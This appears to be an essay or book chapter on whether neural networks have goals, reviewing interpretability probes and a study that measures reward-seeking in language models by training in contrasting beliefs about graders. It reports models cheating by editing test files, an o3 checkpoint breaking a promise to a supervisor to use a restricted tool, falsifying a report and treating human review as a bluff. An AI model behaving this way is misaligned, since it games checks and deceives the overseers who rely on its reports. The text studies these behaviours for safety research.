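| Letting the network go on learning | Where corrections lead | Buckner |

### From features to desires

Probes and interventions could show that a state represents the coin's position without showing that the robot wants the coin. Knowing which concepts are active in a network may not even be enough to tell which proposition it represents. In an example from Chalmers, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

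Chalmers proposes a long-term aim for research on network internals, which he calls thought logging. A program would take the computational facts about a system, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. It would produce a running list of the system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. For the robot, the list might include the goal of touching a coin, the judgement with 0.9 confidence that a coin is on the left, and the goal of rolling left.

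Nobody has such a program, and probes don't extend easily to goals. The engineer can label a corridor by where the coin lies, but to train a probe for goals she would need examples of networks or runs whose goals she already knew. A probe also finds only what its designer looked for. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It is a second network trained to re-describe the first network's activations using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look at what activates each unit. One autoencoder, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million units with about 100 active at any time, and one of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that unit, the model mentioned the bridge constantly.

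People can easily read too much into the label on such a unit. Chalmers discusses one labelled "sycophancy", which was active when the model flattered people. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery or even having the concept, so the unit may track flattering behaviour rather than a thought about flattery. The same doubt would apply to a unit labelled "pleasing the grader".

He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment from standing ones. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep, for example. In a network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the standing ones in the weights. So a network may still have a goal even if a probe detects no sign of it in the current activations.

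Interventions can help identify attitudes if the system has more than one goal. Suppose the robot sometimes seeks coins and sometimes a charger. Editing a belief-like state from "coin on the left" to "coin on the right" should make the robot turn around only while it is seeking coins. Editing a desire-like state from "coins" to "charger" should send it to the charger wherever the coins are. If a network had two states that behaved like this, it would be reasonable to say that one works like a belief and the other like a desire. The first robot, which only rolled to one place, may not contain two such states.

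### Plans in game-playing networks

In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers could partly control where the mouse went by changing these activations. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context. The channels could have represented the cheese, its image or a place to go.

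In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game, but it behaved as if it planned ahead. The researchers asked whether it represented two facts about each square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each were up, down, left, right or never.

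Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe read only the 32 activations at the position corresponding to one square, and the labels came from what the agent went on to do. The probes did far better than baseline probes that read the board itself. The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game. The plan the probes decoded became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was computing the plan during those steps.

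For the interventions, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

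| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points, so a few of the vectors must have worked quite often. This may be easy in a level with only two routes, since anything that disturbs the agent on one could divert it to the other. The probe vectors were still much more reliable, and the plan that the probes decoded after an intervention often followed the long route too.

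This is good evidence for Harding's first two conditions. The states carry information about what the agent will do, and the agent acts on them. They are also more like intentions than predictions, because changing them changes the behaviour to match. (Causal theories, which exclude contents that lie in the future, couldn't accept either description.)

But the experiment altered only the agent's route. In every success, the boxes still ended up on the targets. The agent may be aiming at that arrangement, at the solved level, or at the reward that comes with it, and the same plan for pushing boxes would achieve all three. To tell these goals apart, an experimenter would need levels in which some targets bring no reward, and an agent that could find out which ones.

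### A map with the goal marked on it

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text, with one token per cell, and had to move step by step to a goal square. The probes had to use activations from the model and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid.

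A linear probe correctly classified 39% of cells in 11 × 11 grids, and a probe with a hidden layer correctly classified 76%. The decoded map was coarse because the probes found most goal squares but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Their best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode.

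Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes would have been correct moves in the grid decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded one. This comparison could help separate a false belief from a different goal, but the figure needs a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as right even on a map with the goal marked at random. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the single most probable decoded grid. Counting several possible positions for the agent and goal reversed this result, but including more positions makes it easier for any move to count as right.

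The evidence that the model used the map was weaker than in Sokoban. When the researchers patched in activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if the patch covered all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect. The probes may therefore have read a copy of the information that the model wasn't using, or one of several copies.

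Even a map that causally affects the model's behaviour would be a record of where the goal is, not a desire to get there. It is also unclear whether the probe's "goal" label stands for the square the model is trying to reach or just the symbol that marks that square in the text. An experimenter could test this by adding a second square with the same symbol and telling the model to avoid it. If the probe labelled both squares as the goal, the label would stand for the symbol.

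The model also had a weakness that these probes were not designed to detect. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A thought log that listed only the goal in the prompt would have omitted this tendency.

### Representations of graders

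A language model's representation of its grader is comparable to the coin robot's register. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with the same weights, reports several measurements of what it calls grader awareness. The model often reasoned about being graded, sometimes without putting it into words. This awareness increased during training, differed between sets of coding environments, and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against it (pushing the activations away from the corresponding direction) changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarizes the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating showed unspoken awareness of being graded, and 6% showed an actively exploitative kind.

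Højmark and colleagues give further details from Anthropic's system cards. For the earlier model Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never mentioned it either. For Fable 5, linear probes showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easily it could cheat the scoring. The difference grew over training. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

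By Harding's first two conditions, the model represents graders. The representation carries information about grading, and the model uses it. The drop in reward might seem to show more, namely that the model wants the grader's approval, but it doesn't. Covering the robot's camera would lower its reward too, and nobody would infer that the robot wants camera images. At least four roles for the grader representation would explain the results:

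- The model wants a high score for its own sake.
- It wants a high score because it expects low scores to change its weights, or for some other further end.
- It wants to do the task well, and uses what it knows about the grader as evidence of what the task requires.
- It recognizes a kind of situation, as people recognize an exam, and adopts the style that goes with it.

The effect on communication fits the last of these well. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a related experiment in which steering a model towards or away from grading slightly reduced its accuracy. Strong steering away from grading led to wrongly formatted answers or friendly prose about the problem with no definite answer. On 100 programming tasks with hidden tests, performance did not differ significantly between steering towards grading and steering away from it. So steering against grader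 awareness could lower reward merely because a scoring program can't parse the answers. An experimenter could check this by having people rescore the answers for substance alone.

To separate the other roles, the experimenter would have to change what the model represents the grader as rewarding, not just how strongly it represents a grader. Telling the model that the tests check only the layout may also change its beliefs about what the user wants. Editing its activations could avoid this side effect, and probes could check whether those beliefs had stayed the same. If they had, a model that wants a high score would stop fixing bugs, while one that uses the grader only as evidence of what the user wants would have no reason to stop. The experimenter could then edit the model's belief that low scores lead to retraining, to test whether it wanted high scores only to avoid retraining. So far,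 researchers have changed such beliefs mainly by further training, not by editing activations.

The representation of hackable environments is just as ambiguous. It could be about how easily the scoring can be cheated, or about something that correlates with this in training, such as a visible test file or a vague task description. Testing the probe on a secure environment with a visible test file, and on an insecure one without, would help to distinguish these. Even if the representation is about how easily the scoring can be cheated, it wouldn't show that the model wants to cheat, because a model that wanted to avoid cheating would need it just as much.

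*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an experiment in which the goal was known to the experimenters in advance. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever it thought reward models (networks that score answers in training) rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Four other teams tried to discover this objective, and three succeeded. Sparse autoencoders revealed knowledge of the reward models' preferences within the model's representation of the AI assistant, but a model could have that knowledge without having the goal. The stronger evidence for the goal was that the model also did things that it believed reward models rate highly but that training had never reinforced.

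### Separating the candidates

The coin robot shows what a complete set of tests would need. The table covers the case where the engineer has the variant that takes the register as an input, that variant can learn within a run, and she has found separate states to edit.

| Rival contents | Inputs that separate them | Edit to make | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin or the right-hand end | Coins at the left | Write "coin on the left" into the state for the coin's position | A robot that seeks the end still rolls right |
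| The coin or the closed switch | Aluminium coins and steel washers | Make a steel coin register as too light to close the switch | A robot that seeks a closed switch passes it by |
| The closed switch or the 1 | A plate that writes a 1 without closing the switch | Make the robot expect a 1 from a place with no switch to press | Only a robot that seeks 1s goes there |
| The 1 as goal or as evidence | A false 1 with an untouched coin in view | Write "1" into the state that follows the register | A robot that uses the 1 as evidence starts again when it sees the coin |

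The network may not have separate states for coins and for the switch. If the engineer can't alter what the network registers about coins without also altering what it registers about the switch, or the reverse, Harding suggests it may be genuinely indeterminate which of the two the state represents. The robot that never met an aluminium coin in training is probably in this position, since nothing in its training made its network treat coins and switch-closers differently.

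The table omits the coin and the coin-like image because editing can't separate them. Two scenes that produce the same camera image produce the same activations, so a single glance at a coin puts the network in the same state as a single glance at a perfect photograph of one. The engineer can check whether one state responds to coins seen face-on, edge-on and in dim light, which would at least rule out that the state is about any single image. She can also let the robot drive round the photograph and see whether it gives up. But the activations can't show whether G was about the coin during that first glance.

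### What the network doesn't contain

Suppose a second engineer trains an identical robot in a factory where there are no coins, only bottle caps weighted with steel and printed to look exactly like coins. It receives the same images and rewards as the first robot, so it ends up with the same weights. Every probe and intervention gives the same result on both. On Millikan's theory, however, the first robot's G is about coins and the second's is about caps, because those are what past successes required. Shea's theory would presumably agree, but Neander's might not, because both networks respond to the same visible features.

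For Millikan and Shea, no amount of work on the network can replace the training record. Causal theories, including Fodor's, also require knowing what actually set off the state. Buckner's theory depends on the learning rule and the environment in which learning would continue, while success semantics depends on which outcomes in the world would fulfil the robot's desires. Interpretationists need to know the robot's surroundings to decide which beliefs would be reasonable for it. Even for Egan, the network supplies only the mathematical function, not the gloss "coin".

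According to Millière and Buckner, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that training a language model to predict the next word gives its states only functions concerned with text, whereas fine-tuning on human preferences can select states because they contribute to factually accurate answers. If so, similar states in two models could be about words in one and about the world in the other because the models were scored differently in training.

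Chalmers accepts that many contents depend on the environment, but thinks interpreters can often attribute a narrower kind that doesn't, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Both robots would then have a goal concerning the shiny round thing in the corridor. That is enough to predict what they will do in any corridor, without distinguishing coins from caps. It still leaves open whether the goal is to touch the shiny thing or to get the 1 that follows.

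## Testing reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader

The coin robot can learn what its register does only by trying things and seeing what happens. A language model can learn about its grader by reading, so an experimenter can change the model's beliefs about the grader without changing the grader itself. If the model's behaviour changes to match, it depended on those beliefs. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure reward-seeking based on this idea. They measure how strongly a model's behaviour responds to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The result applies only to the kind of task they test, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

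### Teaching a model something false

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to write the new information in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues added a note to short programming tasks saying that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. The models leaned towards the grader's style, but the size of the effect depended on where the note appeared, and a small change could reverse it. With the note in the user's message, OpenAI's model gpt-5.5 favoured the grader's style by 19 percentage points in one comparison and by 40 in another. After the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, the model slightly disfavoured that style in both comparisons. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the grader's stated preference might be a trap.

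The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains the belief into the model's weights. They described a fictional world in which, for example, the grader rewards a certain style. A language model then expanded the description into about 4,600 invented memos, news articles, transcripts and other documents, and the model under study trained on them as if they were ordinary text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but leave out how AI models respond to it, because the model under study might just copy that response.

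The styles came in three pairs, and in each pair neither option is the correct one:

- building a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop that adds items one at a time
- putting text in double or single quotation marks
- writing code that catches errors and carries on, or code that stops at the first error

### Why the documents describe two authorities

If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in their early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership cares about complying with EU law, and wrote comprehensions to please the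 leadership. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so it didn't show which authority the model was trying to please.

The final method sets two authorities against each other. There are four in all: the grader, the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding assistants (the "users"), OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which the researchers included as a control because they expected it to matter least. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a certain feature and that the other authority wants its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

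$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} .$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 1.39 + 0.41, or about 1.79. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The logarithm matters for features a model shows almost always or almost never. A rise from 95% to 99% is only 4 percentage points, but it gives a gap of 1.65 because the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

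A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The model may care about neither authority, it may care about both equally, or it may not have absorbed the documents.

### Models with planted loyalties

To test whether the gap tracks a model's goal, the researchers needed models whose goals they already knew. They put gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, in simulated workplaces where the authorities disagreed, and instructed it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the edited runs. Repeating this for each authority gave them one model that pleased the grader, one that pleased users and one that pleased the leadership.

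On a set of 100 short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected result on three further sets of coding tasks, but the user-pleasing model did not. Its average gap between users and the grader on those three sets slightly favoured the grader.

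Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and had learned to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so the new training had to work against both tendencies. Asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own authorities 94% and 99% of the time. The user-pleasing model's gap had also moved towards users on all four sets, compared with the original model's.

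But in new workplace conflicts, before it read any documents, the user-pleasing model had sided with users 72% of the time, about as often as the other two models sided with their own authorities. Either its tendency to side with users didn't extend to the coding tasks, or the method failed to detect it. It is therefore safer to use the method to compare two versions of one model, since a single gap may have the wrong sign.

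### Four checkpoints of o3

In the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues made such comparisons using four checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that trained capabilities without any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style pairs, six authority pairs and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

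Averaged over the 14 sets, the grader's lead over users, the leadership and EU law grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint. The researchers put the probability of a real increase at almost exactly 1 in each case. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's lead was clear on the short Python tasks, but on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that its lead over users had grown was only 0.17.

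Later checkpoints also mention the documents' content more often in their reasoning, which might explain the rise without any change in their goals. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference, and the rise remained. But on ten of the 14 task sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers, so the check relies on few cases. They also studied only this run, and vigji did not find the effect in the open model Olmo.

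### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because quotation marks matter little to anyone. The model gets a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted tool, and it gets access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. It can then either admit that it can't finish the task or break its promise. Some copies of the model had read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Other copies had read documents in which these roles were reversed.

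| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore changed the rate little, while reading that it rewards honesty changed it a lot. We would expect this if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they all made honesty and promises more salient.

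In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure, then reasons that unit tests will probably decide its score. It promises not to use the tool and then uses it. In another test, where it had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

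### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing the tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its unmodified original and averaged the difference in comprehensions across the grader's three rivals.

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
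| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why these models became more responsive to the grader's Python preferences. Redwood's researchers had also independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The small numbers for Kimi K2.5 may partly reflect a poor fit, because its documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, although the model comes from Moonshot. Its results on the promise-breaking tasks were too uncertain to show a clear increase.

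### What the dependence test makes of this

The test adapted from Fodor is whether a system would still pursue an outcome that brought no reward, and whether it would still pursue reward without the outcome. If the outcome is keeping the promise, the late o3 checkpoint mostly gives it up when it believes the grader rewards something else. It also does what it thinks the grader rewards even when the leadership wants the opposite. By this test, the grader's approval is a better candidate for the checkpoint's goal than keeping the promise.

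The contrast that stops beliefs from spreading also has a drawback, because when two goals conflict, behaviour reveals only the stronger one. The late checkpoint may care about honesty but care more about approval. An experimenter could look for the weaker goal with documents that say users want double quotation marks and the grader ignores quotation style. A model that switched to double quotation marks would be doing something for users that it didn't expect the grader to reward. Stating that the grader ignores style would also make it harder for the model to infer the grader's preferences from the users'.

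The coding styles raise a further difficulty. In their reasoning, the o3 checkpoints often mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never those of users, the leadership or EU law, though they could report these when asked directly. If a model doesn't think of a user's wish for loops during a task, it hasn't decided to disappoint the user by writing comprehensions. It may even take the grader's preference as a sign of good code, in which case belief has spread from one authority to another after all. The promise test is less open to this objection because the promise is in the model's own conversation.

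### Do the models believe the documents?

The measurement works only if training on the documents changes a model's beliefs but not its goals. Recall, however, depended partly on the goals. One leadership-pleasing model was trained on documents saying that EU law requires comprehensions and that the leadership prefers loops. It answered questions about the leadership correctly almost every time, but questions about EU law only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it answered the EU questions correctly every time, so it could learn the fact, but its loyalty interfered with its answers. This bias would exaggerate a model's preference for the authority it serves, but it wouldn't make the model appear to serve a different one.

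A model might also realize that someone had planted the information. Højmark and colleagues used language models to scan about 80,000 answers for signs of such doubt, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. In the one case they found, a model that had learned to cheat wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that the models wrote down, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, reasoning about oversight could be so elaborate that its researchers couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training.

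*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) raises a different doubt about synthetic documents, which is that a model may accept what they say without this changing how later training affects it. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws. The model accepted this by every behavioural check, even when challenged in a debate. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. Models trained this way often become worse behaved in general, and the documents were supposed to prevent that by changing what cheating meant to the model. Instead, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misaligned behaviour, compared with between 0.25 and 0.36 for models that were not. A sentence in the training prompt presenting cheating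 as acceptable did prevent the effect.

In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already have. Models that then learned to cheat also acquired the preference. Their explanation is that synthetic documents can create new associations but don't easily override old ones. If so, the method probably suits the tests of coding style, since no model has a settled view on whether graders like single quotation marks. It suits the honesty test less well, because half of the copies had to believe that OpenAI's leadership puts finished tasks above honesty. But Jose and Stastny measured how beliefs affect what a model learns from later training, while Højmark and colleagues measured how they affect what it does straight away. A belief might be too shallow to affect later learning but deep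 enough to affect immediate behavior.

Even a firmly held belief may not be about the right thing. The documents describe an imaginary OpenAI grader, and the measurement assumes that the model connects it with whatever will score its present answer. Højmark and colleagues expect it to, because any capable model has reason to represent the roles of user, developer and grader. On a best-correlation theory, however, the model's "grader" state may be about the words that people use for graders. An experimenter could place a real scoring program in the model's workspace, with rules that contradict the documents. A model that read the rules and changed its style would be applying its idea of a grader to the program that scores it. (A visible grader might also make the model suspect a test, so a failure to change would prove little.)

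### Approval as an end or as a means

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. The difference matters because the second kind has no reason to behave well once graders can no longer affect whether it gets what it ultimately wants.

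*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows how hard it is to tell the two apart by watching a model. In its experiments, o3 checkpoints received a simple instruction and a hint that disobeying it would earn reward. Late in capabilities training, the model often followed the hint, but not when the reward was relabelled as a "cost" or "loss". It sometimes followed the hint even after reading that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. One commenter took this as evidence that the model cared only about immediate reward, since a model with a long-term plan would avoid exposing itself. The reply was that the model often convinced itself the review was a bluff. A model with a long-term plan might also judge, correctly, that nobody would do expensive retraining over a toy example.

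The dependence test still lacks a case in which a model can get approval without its supposed benefit, or the benefit without approval. Synthetic documents could provide one by describing a new grader that rewards comprehensions but whose scores go into a log that nobody uses. They would also describe a separate program that selects models for retraining based only on their quotation marks and exempts those that use double ones. A piece of code can have both features, so each answer tests both motives. The experimenter would train other copies of the model on documents that reverse the stated preference for one feature or both, then calculate a gap for each feature.

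| Follows the grader whose scores have no effect? | Uses the quotation marks that prevent retraining? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It wants approval for itself, or follows graders out of habit |
| No | Yes | It wanted approval as a way to avoid retraining |
| Yes | Yes | It wants both, or it avoids retraining and also follows graders out of habit |
| No | No | It wanted approval for some other benefit, or the documents had no effect |

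The experimenter would also need a comparison group whose documents are the same except that low scores do lead to retraining. Suppose the gap for comprehensions is 2.0 in that group. If the gap is 1.8 when the scores go unused, the supposed benefit explains little of the model's deference, but if it is 0.2, the benefit explains most of it. A drop to 0.2 could also mean the model thinks less about a grader that doesn't matter, so the experimenter would have to check how well each group recalls the documents. She could validate the design on two models with planted goals, one trained to want approval regardless of its consequences and the other to avoid retraining.

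Habit is the hardest alternative to rule out. The write-up of the toy environment points out that a model with a long-term aim might come to seek reward without thinking about the aim, because this worked so well in training. A further version of the documents could describe a program that retrains models precisely because they write the comprehensions that the powerless grader likes. A model that wanted to avoid retraining would then have a reason to stop writing them. A model that carried on might want approval for its own sake, or its habit might be too strong for a belief about retraining to break.

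Jose and Stastny's results suggest that experimenters should introduce a new grader rather than try to persuade the model that scores never matter, because the model has long associated scores with training. A model might also seek approval for reasons other than its effect on training. Redwood Research argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, so an experimenter would have to repeat the design for each. For example, one version could use documents saying that the grader's scores affect whether a company deploys the model but never change its weights.
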